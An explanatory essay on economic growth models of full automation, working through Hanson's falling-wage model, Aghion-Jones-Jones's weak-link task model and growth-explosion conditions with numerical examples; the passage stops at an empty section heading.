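# Growth models of full automation: Hanson, Aghion-Jones-Jones and Nordhaus on wages and economic singularity

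## How a growth model sets wages and growth

Growth economics studies why total output rises over decades and who receives the income from it. A few growth economists examine what happens when machines can do people's work, particularly whether wages would fall and growth explode. Three works that build on the same few ideas have shaped that discussion. Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), found that once machines can take any job, wages can fall as fast as the cost of machines. Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth* (a 2017 working paper, published in 2019), worked out how much a few tasks that stay hard to improve can limit growth. Nordhaus, in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (a 2015 paper, published in a journal in 2021), modeled a sharp acceleration of growth driven by information technology and searched US data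 for signs of one.

### Output, wages and income shares

A production function is a formula that gives total output from the amounts of labor, capital and technology used. Capital here means machines, buildings, software and anything else that people make in order to produce something else. A simple case is

Y = A · K^0.5 · L^0.5

where Y is output, K capital, L labor and A the level of technology. With A = 1, 100 machines and 100 workers, output is 100.

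Adding one worker raises output to about 100.5. This extra half unit is the marginal product of labor, and under competition it sets the wage. An employer gains by hiring as long as a new worker adds more than the wage, and rival employers bid the wage up until that gain is gone. Competition likewise sets the return on a machine equal to its marginal product. If the number of machines rises from 100 to 400, output doubles to 200 and the marginal product of labor doubles to 1, because each worker has more equipment, though no more skill.

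At a wage of 0.5, the 100 workers earn 50 of the 100 units. That is a labor share of 50%, and the owners of capital receive the other 50%, the capital share. The two add up to the whole because this formula has constant returns to scale: doubling both inputs doubles output. One piece of arithmetic follows that matters for everything later:

wage = labor share × output per worker

### Saving and steady growth

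Machines come out of saving. Each year people consume part of output and invest the rest, while some old machines wear out:

next year's K = K − wear + investment

With a single worker, output is the square root of K, the number of machines. If people invest 20% of output and 5% of machines wear out each year, a stock of one machine grows by 15% in a year, because investment is 0.2 and wear is 0.05. With 16 machines, output is 4, and investment and wear are both 0.8. Growth stops there because each additional machine adds less output than the one before.

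Growth beyond that point has to come from better technology. If A improves at a steady rate, the economy settles into balanced growth, which is growth at a constant rate with constant income shares. Capital and output grow at the same rate, the return on capital stays constant, and the wage grows as fast as output per worker.

Economists like this path because the twentieth century looked much like it. In 1961 Nicholas Kaldor listed steady productivity growth, a steady rate of profit and steady income shares among his "stylized facts". Herrendorf, Rogerson and Valentinyi (2019) note in *Growth and the Kaldor Facts* that he presented no systematic data, but they found that most of his list held in postwar American and British figures. Jones (2016) reports a longer American series in *The Facts of Economic Growth*. Income per person grew by 1.76% a year from 1870 to 1929 and by 2.23% a year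 from 1929 to 2007, and the capital share averaged 34.2% between 1948 and 2000. Electricity, tractors and computers all arrived in those years, but none moved the growth rate far from 2% for long.

The fit has weakened since then. Jones puts the capital share at 38.7% by 2012, and Herrendorf and colleagues find slower growth in both countries since the 1970s. Growth was also below 2% before 1900. For Western Europe and the United States taken together, Jones estimates that income per person grew 0.15% a year from 1500 to 1820, 1.24% from 1820 to 1900, and 1.94% from 1900 to 2006. A model of automation therefore has to allow for about 150 years of steadiness, and ideally for the earlier acceleration.

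### How easily machines replace people

The square-root formula implicitly assumes a particular value for the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily machines can replace workers. If wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines, firms use σ% more machines per worker. When σ is below 1, machines and workers are complements, so each is of limited use without the other. When σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and when σ is infinite, they are perfect substitutes, so a machine can take a worker's place.

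A more general production function lets σ vary:

Y = (0.5·K^r + 0.5·L^r)^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

This example keeps one worker and raises the number of machines from 1 to 100. For σ = 0.5, r is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or 1.98. The other rows use the same method, with σ = 1 as the limiting case, which gives the square-root formula again.

| | Output | Capital share | Wage | Return per machine |
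|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start (1 machine, any σ) | 1 | 50% | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 100 machines, σ = 0.5 | 1.98 | 1% | 1.96 | 0.0002 |
| 100 machines, σ = 1 | 10 | 50% | 5 | 0.05 |
| 100 machines, σ = 2 | 30.25 | 91% | 2.75 | 0.275 |
| 100 machines, perfect substitutes | 50.5 | 99% | 0.5 | 0.5 |

With σ = 0.5, the worker limits output. Even a million machines would leave output just short of 2, and nearly all the income would go to the worker because machines are plentiful and the worker is scarce. *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages* gives the intuition that extra factories produce very little when there is hardly anyone to run them. With perfect substitutes, the worker no longer limits output, which rises fiftyfold while the wage stays the same.

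In the σ = 2 row, the wage rises to five and a half times its original level even though labor's share falls from 50% to 9%, because 9% of the new, much larger output is worth more than 50% of the old output. A falling labor share therefore doesn't imply a falling wage. The wage doesn't fall in any of these rows, so adding machines is not enough to cut it, at least in this formula.

A change in the formula itself can cut the wage. In these models, automation switches a task (one step of production) from labor to capital. Let β be the fraction of tasks that machines do, and let output be K^β · L^(1−β), still with one worker. With 100 machines, raising β from 0.5 to 0.78 lifts the wage from 5 to about 8, and raising it further to 0.95 lowers the wage to about 4. With only 2 machines, every increase in β above one half lowers the wage. Automation raises the wage when machines are plentiful and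 enough tasks remain for workers, and otherwise lowers it.

Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, prove a general version of this. Under competition and constant returns, the labor share that gives the highest wage depends only on capital per worker. They estimate that twelve rich countries, including the United States, are still above that share, so more automation would raise average wages. The US labor share fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019. They estimate that the decline since 1954 accounts for about 16% of US real wage growth up to 2019.

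The theorem is more solid than the estimate. The estimate uses the logarithm of capital per hour of work, measured for the United States in dollars. Measuring the same capital in thousands of dollars makes that logarithm negative, which could reverse the result. Autor and Kausik also assume that technology or the accumulation of capital lowered the labor share. If firms' market power lowered it instead, they expect wages to fall along with it.

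The size of σ matters just as much for growth. Suppose the earlier economy still invests 20% of output and loses 5% of its machines a year, with no change in technology. Growth stops at 7 machines and an output of 1.75 when σ = 0.5, and at 16 machines and an output of 4 when σ = 1. With perfect substitutes, growth never stops, because the return on a machine stays at 0.5 however many there are. The growth rate settles at 5% a year, sustained by saving alone. If technology also improved, the growth rate itself would keep rising, and this possibility is the starting point for growth explosions.

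Estimates of σ for the real economy are mostly near or below 1, where labor remains a bottleneck. Autor and Kausik cite studies that put it between 0.5 and 1.5, and their own US estimate is 0.92. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) cites a 2025 estimate by Alwyn Young of about 0.4 to 0.5. But all of this evidence comes from economies in which people still did many tasks that no machine could do. Full automation, in which machines can do every task and output no longer requires human labor, would move the economy to the bottom row of the table, and past values of σ can't show whether or when that will happen.

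### Baumol's cost disease

Complementarity also applies between industries. In William Baumol's standard example from the 1960s, a half-hour piece for five horn players takes two and a half hours of labor. Playing it faster to save labor would make the performance worse, while factories become more productive every year.

Suppose a town of 100 workers wants manufactured goods and concerts in equal numbers, and each worker can supply one of either. Fifty people make goods and fifty perform. Then factory productivity rises tenfold while performers' productivity stays the same. About 9 workers now make all the goods and 91 perform, so the town has 91 of each, a gain of 82%. Another tenfold rise frees 8 more workers to perform and brings the town to 99 of each, a gain of only 9%. Further improvements in the factories can't bring the town past 100 of each, because every concert still requires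 one worker.

The price of a concert also rises, from one manufactured good to a hundred, because musicians' pay has to keep up with what they could earn in the factory. Concerts' share of the town's spending rises from half to 99%. This is Baumol's cost disease, the tendency of activities that improve slowly to take a growing share of spending and so hold back overall growth.

The example is extreme, since people in it can't swap concerts for goods at all, but the pattern also appears in real data. In *Baumol's Diseases*, Nordhaus examined US industries from 1948 to 2001 and found that prices rose faster in the stagnant ones, whose growing share of the economy tended to lower overall productivity growth. Computing may be the most striking case. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, notes that a desktop computer now has 100 million times more transistors than people had access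 to in the 1970s, but its users are nowhere near 100 million times more productive because they still have to decide what to compute.

### Earlier answers

In 1821 Ricardo added a chapter to *On The Principles of Political Economy and Taxation* to withdraw his earlier view that machinery benefits every class. In his example, a capitalist who spends £13,000 a year on wages sets half the men to building a machine. The next year his profit is still £2,000, but so much of his capital is tied up in the machine that only £5,500 is left for wages. Ricardo thought that inventions usually arrive gradually and that new saving would in time restore the demand for labor. John Maynard Keynes was less worried in *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930). He described "technological unemployment", in which people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it, as "only a temporary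 phase of maladjustment". He predicted that living standards would be four to eight times as high within a century.

Much later, *Workers, Machines, and Economic Growth* (Zeira, 1998) presented the first of these models to tie automation closely to growth. In the simple version that Aghion and colleagues use, output combines many tasks. A worker can do any of them, and a machine can do those that have been automated. Output is Y = A · K^β · L^(1−β), the formula used above, where β is both the share of tasks automated and the capital share. If technology improves at rate g, output per worker grows in the long run at g/(1 − β). With g at 1.33% a year, growth is 2% when a third of tasks are automated and 4% when two thirds are, and it rises without limit as β approaches 1. Neither growth nor the capital share showed much of a trend through most of the twentieth century, although the model implies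 that two centuries of automation should have raised both steadily.

On wages, the most optimistic argument is Herbert Simon's, from a 1965 book called *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management*. The economist Joshua Gans revived it in *An old result on automation and wages* (2019). Suppose a unit of output needs a units of labor and b units of capital, and let w be the wage and i the interest rate. Competition makes cost equal price:

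w·a + (1 + i)·b = 1

If a unit of output takes 0.5 units of labor (a) and 0.4 units of capital (b), and the interest rate is 5%, the wage is 1.16. A new method that cuts the capital needed to 0.3 raises the wage to 1.37. One that instead cuts the labor needed to 0.4 raises it to 1.45. As long as savers keep supplying capital at the same interest rate, workers get the whole gain, because labor is the only input whose supply cannot expand.

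Simon saw one exception, in which a method that saves labor but needs more capital could make capital scarce and push up interest. If the labor requirement a falls to 0.4 while the capital requirement b rises to 0.5, and interest goes from 5% to 10%, the new method is still cheaper but the wage drops to about 1.13. Francesco Caselli and Alan Manning independently reached Simon's conclusion in 2019, using a more general model. The economist Ben Moll replied to Gans that he and two colleagues could overturn the result by assuming that capital is harder to expand.

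In Simon's equation, workers receive the gains because every method of production uses some labor. Under full automation, the labor coefficient a is zero, so the wage drops out of the equation.

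## When machines can take any job: Hanson's falling wage

In Hanson's model of full automation, the cost of machines determines the wage. Later papers cite the model as a 2001 work, but Hanson (1998) announced a first draft to a mailing list on September 30, 1998, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence*. The summary already included the wage result and the finding that growth could rise tenfold or more.

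### The wage as a machine's rental cost

Hanson starts from a production function with three inputs, using illustrative income shares as exponents:

Y = A · L^0.25 · K^0.5 · M^0.02

M is ordinary computers, which help workers without replacing them, and K is all other capital, including education. L is labor, both by people and by machines intelligent enough to do whatever a person does. A machine worker and an ordinary computer each cost P, which halves every two years.

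Using such a machine for a year costs its owner the interest on the purchase price, plus the value the machine loses as new ones get cheaper. With an interest rate I, this comes to

rental cost = (I − rate of change of P) · P

A price that halves every two years falls at a continuous rate of 34.7% a year, so at 5% interest the annual rental cost is about 40% of the price.

Firms build no machine workers while the rental cost exceeds the wage. Until then all labor is human and the wage is a quarter of output per person, so it rises with output, by about 2.8% a year in Hanson's example. Suppose the wage is $40,000 and a machine worker would rent for 100 times as much. The wage and the rental cost meet after about 12 years, at roughly $56,000. From then on, no firm will pay a person more than a machine's rental cost, and firms can order as many machines as they like, so the wage equals that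 cost. If the interest rate stays constant, the wage then halves every two years. The earlier gain is gone after one year, and after ten years the wage is below $2,000. Hanson notes that it could fall below what a person needs to live on, if machines can run on less.

Wages can fall while output grows only if the number of workers grows faster than output. With Hanson's numbers, the workforce doubles about every ten months and soon consists almost entirely of machines. He calls this Malthusian because the population grows as fast as demand for its labor allows and consumption per worker falls.

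Machines can replace workers even if their price never falls. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, point out that steadily rising wages will eventually exceed any constant cost of a machine worker. If wages grew 2.8% a year, the machine in the example would become worth building after about 160 years instead of 12. In Hanson's model the wage would then level off.

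Newer models also link wages to machine costs. In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI* (2026), workers whom AI can replace earn exactly the price of AI during the transition. In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), AI that perfectly substitutes for labor lowers both the wage and its own rental rate.

### How fast output grows

Hanson's growth formula, in words, is

output growth = (technology growth + labor share × population growth + computer share × rate of fall in computer prices) / (1 − capital share − computer share)

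Here the labor share covers only people. When machines take over people's jobs, labor's share of 0.25 is added to the computer share. Hanson sets population growth at 1.5% a year and technology growth at 1%.

| | Human labor share | Computer share | Output growth per year | Output doubles in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before machine workers | 0.25 | 0.02 | 4.3% | 16 years |
| After, with some human-only jobs | 0.05 | 0.22 | 31% | 27 months |
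| After, with none | 0 | 0.27 | 45% | 18 months |

Growth speeds up because a much larger part of production now relies on an input that quickly gets cheaper, which raises the top of the fraction fivefold, and because output can now buy more workers, which halves the bottom. Growth is very sensitive to the bottom of the fraction. If all three shares are a fifth larger, with slower technology growth to keep the starting rate the same, output doubles in less than six months.

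The middle row covers services that customers want from a person, perhaps for the status of having a human servant. Labor's share drops to a fifth of its old level, but the wage again rises with output. Output per person grows by about 30% a year, so the wage returns to its old level in five or six years and keeps rising. A small protected share slows growth only somewhat, but it makes wages eventually rise instead of fall.

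In another variant, technology and computer prices improve with experience instead of at fixed rates, so faster growth speeds up these improvements, which raises growth further. Lowering the human labor share from 0.25 to 0.241 cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months in this variant, but only to 14 years in the main model. At 0.24, no steady growth rate exists and growth keeps accelerating. Hanson sets this variant aside so that nobody can attribute the dramatic results to a peculiar model.

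### Taking over one job after another

In the simplest model machines become able to do every job at once. Hanson's second model lines jobs up from those in which people have the least advantage over computers to those in which they have the most. Computers do a fraction β of the jobs, up to a border job, and people do the rest. At the border, hiring a person and renting computers cost the same for the same work, so

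wage = rental cost of a computer × human advantage at the border

If a person does the border job as well as 50 computers, the wage is the rent on 50 computers. As computers get cheaper, the border moves into jobs where people have a larger advantage, so the rent per computer falls while the number of computers needed to match a person rises.

The wage also equals output per person times labor's share, which shrinks in proportion to 1 − β. This is why automation hurts little at first. Going from 1% to 2% of jobs automated cuts labor's share by about 1%, while going from 98% to 99% cuts it in half. In Hanson's example, if the human advantage is three times as large in the job at the 75% mark as in the one at the 25% mark, computers could go from the 25% mark to the 75% mark in four years, with output per person growing 22% a year. Computer rents fall by three quarters over those years and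 the advantage triples, so the wage ends at about three quarters of its old level, even though output per person has more than doubled.

The wage ultimately depends on people's advantage over computers in the hardest jobs. If that advantage has an upper limit, it eventually stops growing at the border, and the wage falls nearly as fast as computer prices. If it has no limit and grows quickly enough, the wage can keep rising. This is a demanding condition, since at Hanson's prices the advantage at the border would have to double every two years. People would also have to remain the cheaper choice for some jobs however cheap computers became. A limit seems more likely because brains have finite computing capacity, but customers who insist on a human could remove it.

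### Fixed resources and interest rates

The exponents in Hanson's production function add up to 0.77, so doubling every input raises output by only about 71%. The usual reason for such diminishing returns is an input that nobody can double, such as land. Hanson chose these exponents to keep growth steady and his estimates conservative. They do lower the growth estimates, but they also make the outlook for wages worse.

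In *The ambiguous effect of full automation on wages*, Trammell works out when wages fall. He assumes that capital becomes very plentiful and the technology that makes workers themselves more productive does not improve.

| Doubling all inputs makes output | Wage if machines are close but imperfect substitutes | Wage if machines are perfect substitutes |
|---|---|---|
| less than double | rises or falls | falls |
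| double | rises | rises or falls |
| more than double | rises | rises |

Adding robots resembles adding people. If a country's population and capital both double and returns to scale are constant, each worker has as much equipment as before and earns the same. But if land is scarce, each worker has less of it to work with, and wages fall. For example, if output equals the square root of the number of workers, human or robot, and workers earn their marginal product, a lone worker's wage is 0.5 and falls to 0.05 when 99 robots are added.

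Wages can also fall under constant returns, if robots draw capital away from the tools that people use. In the earlier economy, one worker with 100 machines earned a wage of 5, and each machine earned 0.05. If capital can earn 0.1 in factories that employ nobody, owners move it there until only 25 machines remain with the worker, and the wage drops to 2.5.

Hanson's own case changes too when returns are constant. If wages and computer rents fell while the interest rate stayed put, goods would cost less to make than they sell for. Firms would borrow to expand, which would push interest rates up, and a higher interest rate raises the rental cost of a machine and therefore the wage. In Trammell and Korinek's version, the wage grows at

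technology growth − capital share × rate at which machine workers get cheaper

where the capital share covers only ordinary equipment. With technology growth of 1% and a capital share of 0.5, the wage rises as long as machine workers get cheaper by less than 2% a year. At Hanson's 34.7% it still falls, by about 16% a year, or half as fast as in his model. The interest rate meanwhile doubles roughly every four years. Caselli and Manning (2019), in *Robot arithmetic*, are more optimistic, finding that average wages rise when investment goods get cheaper relative to consumer goods. But that conclusion, like Simon's, relies on a steady interest rate.

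Trammell and Korinek put the income share of natural resources below 5%, far less than the 23% by which Hanson's exponents fall short of one. Constant returns are therefore a fair approximation today, though perhaps not for an economy many times larger.

The constant interest rate is less of a problem within Hanson's own model. He needs it to be constant only while growth is constant. When growth jumps from 4.3% to 45%, interest rises one for one with it under the preferences he gives as an example, say from 6% to 47%. That would double a machine's rental cost once, which would delay the fall in wages by about two years.

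Hanson also admits that his model leaves out new kinds of jobs. These have helped workers in the past, and Trammell and Korinek warn that counting only the automation of existing tasks may make full automation look closer than it is. But people have a finite set of abilities, and machines that matched all of those abilities could do the new jobs too.

### Wages can collapse before the last task

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, show that the wage can collapse while people still have tasks that no machine can do. In their model tasks are complements (σ is below 1). Whenever machines take over another task, the economy spreads its machines over more tasks and crowds its workers into fewer. This raises the wage as long as machines are plentiful. Eventually a worker is no scarcer than a machine, and the wage equals the return on capital. With capital and labor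 in comparable units, that point comes at

β = K / (K + L)

With ten units of capital per worker, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91% of tasks. In their example with σ = 0.2, the wage rises steeply until about 80% of tasks are automated, then falls by about 85% before the threshold.

More capital raises the threshold, so the outcome depends on whether saving keeps pace with automation. If machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year, saving keeps up, and output and wages both grow by around 2% a year. If machines take over every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly and then collapse before the 20 years are up. If they do so within five years, wages collapse after about three years. Korinek and Suh also simulate a burst of automation that leaves a long tail of hard tasks. Wages also collapse in that case, but they start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital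 has built up.

Even in the slow scenario, wages eventually fall if production depends on a fixed resource. If 10% of income goes to minerals or land, wages peak after about 10 years and labor stops being scarce after 25, although some tasks always remain for workers. But a society that reserved enough "nostalgic jobs" for people, such as those of judges and priests, could keep wages growing.

How far wages fall is much less certain. Korinek and Suh's parameters imply a starting wage of about 1.4 and a final wage of 0.5. Trammell objects that Korinek and Suh fit a production function to today's economy, then make machines and people perfect substitutes while holding one parameter fixed. Holding a different parameter fixed could give almost any final wage, and he reports that Korinek agreed there was no special reason for their choice.

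### Restrepo's more hopeful version

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, assumes that every kind of work can be replicated with a finite amount of computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. Machines eventually do at least part of every kind of work that growth depends on. A worker who competes with them earns the value of the computing power needed to do the same job. Some less essential work may stay entirely human, but it pays less than the computing power to do it would cost, because otherwise firms would automate it. Labor's share of income goes to zero, as in Hanson's simplest model.

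Yet Restrepo proves that total wages end up at least as high as before AI. Suppose a small, representative group of workers separated from the rest of the economy and produced things the old way. With constant returns, they would produce as much as they earned before AI. If they were earning less than that in the AI economy, separating would raise the combined output. But a competitive economy already produces as much as its resources allow, so wages there must be at least as high on average as before AI.

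Restrepo and Hanson disagree because the value of computing power changes differently in their models. In Restrepo's economy, each additional unit eventually adds a constant amount of output, so its value levels off, whereas in Hanson's each unit adds less than the one before.

Restrepo's proof requires constant returns and that computing power and human skill be the only scarce inputs. A walled-off group that needed land would have to outbid the machines' owners for it. The group would also have to outbid them for tools, which is why the worker in Trammell's example can lose half the wage under constant returns. Restrepo replies that AI would also expand the supply of land and energy, and that the sum of wages and income from such resources would rise. The theorem is about the total, so particular workers can still lose. Their wages drop suddenly if a breakthrough automates the last task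 that only they could do.

In *Discussion*, a published reply, Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025) are much less sure that workers would benefit. They doubt constant returns, because materials such as rare earths may stay scarce and because people change what they buy as they get richer. They also note that Restrepo compares full automation with no automation. Today's workers already benefit from partial automation, and the proof doesn't rule out wages falling from today's level. This is their strongest point, since today's wage is what workers stand to lose.

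Thompson and colleagues also question whether computing power will keep getting cheaper. In the US price data they reproduce, the quality-adjusted price of microprocessors fell by 48% a year from 1994 to 2004 but by only 8% a year from 2008 to 2013. With an 8% annual decline, Hanson's formula gives growth of 14% a year instead of 45%. But they report that the efficiency of the hardware behind language models improved 45-fold between 2014 and 2023, somewhat faster than Hanson assumed, and that better algorithms contributed far more.

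### Income from capital

A falling wage need not make people poor if they own capital. In Hanson's main example, output per human grows by more than 40% a year after the transition. The income of someone who owns a fixed fraction of all capital, including machine workers, would double about every 19 months while the wage halved every two years. Econlib's *What the Future Holds*, a post about a conversation with Hanson, likewise describes robots that have to live on their wages and humans who live well on the land, capital and robots they own.

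Many people own very little, though, and nothing in the model gives them a share. Trammell expects most people to eventually live on investments, even if these start small, or on redistribution. He thinks redistribution could become easier, because taxing robots doesn't discourage them from working. Thompson and colleagues think redistribution may also be needed because the owners of AI could gain so much political power that workers no longer receive their marginal product.

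### The projection for 2025

Hanson cites an earlier projection of his own to show that such fast growth is not absurd. Its median forecast had the world economy moving to a doubling time of one to two years around 2025. The projection comes from *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (Hanson, 1998), which divides two million years of estimated world output into hunting, farming and industry, each growing over a hundred times faster than the one before, and then estimates when the next such jump is due.

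The jump in growth did not come on time. Doubling every two years requires growth of 41% a year. World growth was 3.5% in 2025, according to IMF figures reproduced by the Australian Industry Group (2026). At that rate, output doubles in about 20 years. The IMF's October forecast for 2026 was 3.1%, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026).

Hanson's estimates changed within two years. In June 1998, he expected the change within about 50 years, with a doubling time between one month and four years (Hanson 1998, *Long-Run Growth Trends*). By May 2000, he expected it in the next century, with a doubling time of perhaps two weeks. Estimates based on three or four past transitions will vary like this. The miss counts against the extrapolation more than against the wage model, which contains no date. In that model, wages start to fall whenever the rental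 cost of a machine worker drops to the wage.

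## When some tasks stay hard to improve: Aghion, Jones and Jones

In Hanson's model, where computers take over one job after another, σ is 1, so each job keeps the same share of spending however cheap it becomes. Aghion and colleagues start from a similar list of tasks but set σ below 1. Every task is then a weak link, meaning that a shortage of it limits total output however plentiful everything else is. People can therefore keep most of the income even when machines do nearly all the tasks.

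### Two forces on the capital share

One worker produces one unit of any task, and one machine produces one unit of any automated task. If machines do a fraction β of the tasks, the K machines spread over that fraction and the L workers over the rest:

Y = A · [β·(K/β)^r + (1−β)·(L/(1−β))^r]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ as before

For σ = 0.5 and A = 1, this simplifies to

Y = 1 / (β²/K + (1−β)²/L)

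and the ratio of capital's income to labor's income is (β/(1−β))² · L/K. Automating more tasks raises this ratio, while adding machines lowers it. The table shows both effects for a single worker.

| Tasks automated | Machines | Output | Capital share | Wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 18 | 10.7 | 33% | 7.1 |
| 80% | 18 | 13.2 | 47% | 7.0 |
| 75% | 36 | 12.8 | 20% | 10.2 |
| 80% | 32 | 16.7 | 33% | 11.1 |

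In the third row, twice as many machines do the same tasks as in the first, and their products get so cheap that buyers spend a smaller share of income on them. This is Baumol's cost disease again, and it could explain why farming and manufacturing shrank as a share of the economy as they were automated. In the last row, the two forces cancel out. The wage rises only when machines accumulate, and automation alone barely changes it.

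When σ is below 1, automation acts like an improvement in workers combined with a loss of machines, because workers concentrate on fewer tasks and machines have to cover more. Aghion and colleagues found this surprising, since automation might seem to make capital more productive.

### How labor can keep two-thirds of income

Suppose people save 21% of output, 5% of machines wear out each year, technology is otherwise constant, and machines take over 1% of the remaining tasks each year. The automated fraction of tasks approaches 100% but never reaches it.

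As the remaining fraction 1−β shrinks by 1% a year, its square shrinks by 2%, so the output that a fixed workforce can support grows by 2% a year. Capital keeps pace when investment covers both wear and growth:

0.21·Y = (0.05 + 0.02)·K

The capital-output ratio K/Y is therefore 3. The capital share is β²·Y/K, which approaches one-third as β approaches 1. When machines do 99% of tasks, the whole workforce does the remaining 1% and still earns about two-thirds of all income. Wages grow at 2% a year.

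Faster automation changes the outcome:

| Remaining tasks automated per year | Output growth | Capital-output ratio | Capital share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 3 | 33% |
| 4% | 8% | 1.6 | 62% |
| 8% | 16% | 1 | 100% |
| 12% | 16% | 1 | 100% |

When automation runs faster than 8% a year, saving can't supply machines as fast as automation spreads them over more tasks. Machines become the scarce input, output depends only on their number, and growth stays at the saving rate minus wear, or 16%. Labor's share goes to zero. Aghion and colleagues note this exception in a footnote and credit Restrepo with working it out. It is closely related to Korinek and Suh's finding that wages collapse when automation outruns saving.

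The assumption that technology is otherwise constant is strong, since tractors and computers keep improving after they replace people. Better machines make automated goods even cheaper, which lowers the capital share. Aghion and colleagues call this a shortcoming and try a simulation in which 30-year bursts of automation alternate with 30-year pauses. Benjamin Jones and X. Liu later found a path, described by Jones and Tonetti, on which the effects of automation and better machines on the capital share cancel out.

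Other assumptions about what drives automation give labor a much smaller share. In *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), machines learn tasks from the data that production generates. Automation then outpaces the cost disease, and production ends up relying entirely on capital even though tasks are complements. The task model therefore gives labor two-thirds only under some assumptions about automation.

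### When machines do everything

If machines can do every task in goods production, the formula reduces to Y = A·K, and output grows at

growth of A + saving rate × A − wear

In the example, technology (A) starts at 1 and improves by 1% a year, and the economy initially grows by 17% a year. Growth reaches 38% after 70 years, when A has doubled, and 80% after 140 years. This is a Type I growth explosion, in which growth rates rise without limit but output stays finite at every date.

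Automating research can have a stronger effect. Let φ measure how existing ideas affect the search for new ones: they help if φ is positive and get in the way if it is negative, perhaps because people found the easy ideas first. While researchers still do some essential tasks, the result resembles the worked example. A one-time round of automation raises the level of technology but not its long-run growth. Continuing automation crowds researchers into fewer tasks, and ideas grow at

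(growth in the number of researchers + gain from crowding) / (1 − φ)

If σ is 0.5, the number of researchers is fixed, and 1% of the remaining research tasks are automated each year, the gain from crowding is 2% a year. Ideas then grow by 2% a year if φ is 0, but by only 0.7% if φ is −2.

Once machines do all the research, new ideas arrive at the rate K·A^φ. Capital comes out of output, which itself grows with ideas, so a simplified version puts A in place of K:

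dA/dt = A^(1+φ)

Dividing by A^(1+φ) and integrating from a starting level A₀ gives

A^(−φ) = A₀^(−φ) − φ·t

If φ is positive, the right side reaches zero at t = 1/(φ·A₀^φ), and A is infinite at that date. This is a Type II growth explosion, a mathematical singularity. If φ is zero, growth is constant, and if φ is negative, growth slows.

The growth rate in this equation is A^φ, so the time until the explosion is 1/(φ × the initial growth rate). With φ = 0.5 and initial growth of 2% a year, it is 100 years. Growth would be only 4% after 50 years, then 20% after 90 and 200% after 99. No real economy can produce infinite output, so some limit missing from the equation would have to slow growth before then.

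### Explosions that need only partial automation

With σ below 1, an explosion generally requires machines to do every task. With σ = 1 it doesn't. Goods production then follows Zeira's formula, Y = A·K^β·L^(1−β). If γ is the fraction of research tasks that machines do, and c is a constant that reflects a fixed number of researchers, the two growth equations are, ignoring wear,

growth of K = s·A·L^(1−β) / K^(1−β)

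growth of A = c·K^γ / A^(1−φ)

where s is the saving rate. By the second equation, 1% more capital eventually supports γ/(1−φ)% more ideas. By the first, 1% more ideas support 1/(1−β)% more capital. Going once around the loop therefore turns 1% more capital into γ/((1−φ)(1−β))% more. Growth explodes if that is more than 1%, which means

γ > (1−β)·(1−φ)

If β, γ and φ are all one half, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.25, so growth explodes even though people still do half of all tasks. The condition is much harder to meet when ideas get harder to find. Jones and Tonetti use φ = −2, and at that value, even with fully automated research, growth explodes only if machines also do more than two-thirds of the tasks in goods production. If machines do all of those tasks, the right side is zero, and growth explodes however hard ideas are to find.

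The loop argument explains why growth accelerates, but proving that output becomes infinite at a finite date requires a further argument. The published chapter's proof was wrong, though its threshold is still correct. In the corrected copy, Charles Jones marks the faulty last step, thanks Trammell for finding it and supplying a correct proof, and links to another proof by ChatGPT 5.2 Pro.

### What could prevent an explosion

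One objection is that some essential tasks may always need people. Jones and Tonetti work out how much output rises if machines become infinitely productive at tasks that now account for a given share of costs:

new output / old output = (1 / (1 − share))^(σ/(1−σ))

Software is about 2% of the US economy, so with σ = 0.5, infinite free software would add about 2% to output. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) reports a larger example from the published version of Jones's essay, in which replacing all cognitive labor, assumed to be half of the economy's inputs, would raise GDP by 19%.

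That figure matches the formula with σ = 0.2. At σ = 0.5 the same change would double GDP, and at 0.67 it would quadruple it. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), other models of AI-driven growth use values between 0.5 and 0.67, so much of the pessimism about partial automation depends on the value chosen for σ.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) names human verification as the weak link most likely to last. If AI did 99% of the work and people still had to check it, the checking would limit growth. But this holds only if machines can't learn to check, and Restrepo assumes they can eventually do any kind of work. Permanent weak links may also matter less if the others disappear quickly. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) describes a model by Davidson and colleagues in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

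Ideas may also keep getting harder to find. Part of the reason could be that people need ever longer to learn what others already know, and AI might remove that burden. But if the easy discoveries are gone, AI would face the same problem. Aghion and colleagues compare this to fishing: AI may be a better fisherman, but it doesn't change what is in the pond. They cite evidence that innovation has on average become harder. That makes a growth explosion from research alone less likely, but by the threshold above, it would not prevent one if machines also did everything else.

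Physical limits would constrain even a superintelligence. Computers became about 100 billion times faster after the Second World War, while power plants improved only modestly and are limited by the laws of thermodynamics. If physical tasks are essential, an explosion of machine intelligence does little for output unless it also speeds up innovation in those tasks. Aghion and colleagues consider one case in which a superintelligence rapidly improves physical production and another in which physical productivity has a fixed ceiling. With a ceiling, output can't become infinite, but it could still grow much faster than 2% because the number of machines could keep growing while output per machine stayed constant.

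The last objection is that automation could remove the incentive to innovate. In an appendix, Aghion and colleagues assume that machines do the first step of each innovation and people do the second, and that each innovation displaces the one before. If machines make the first step nearly instantaneous, an innovation earns profits for almost no time, so nobody pays for the human step and growth fades. This seems the weakest objection, since it depends on people still being needed for the second step. Governments could also pay for research that firms no longer find profitable.

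### Measuring the weak links

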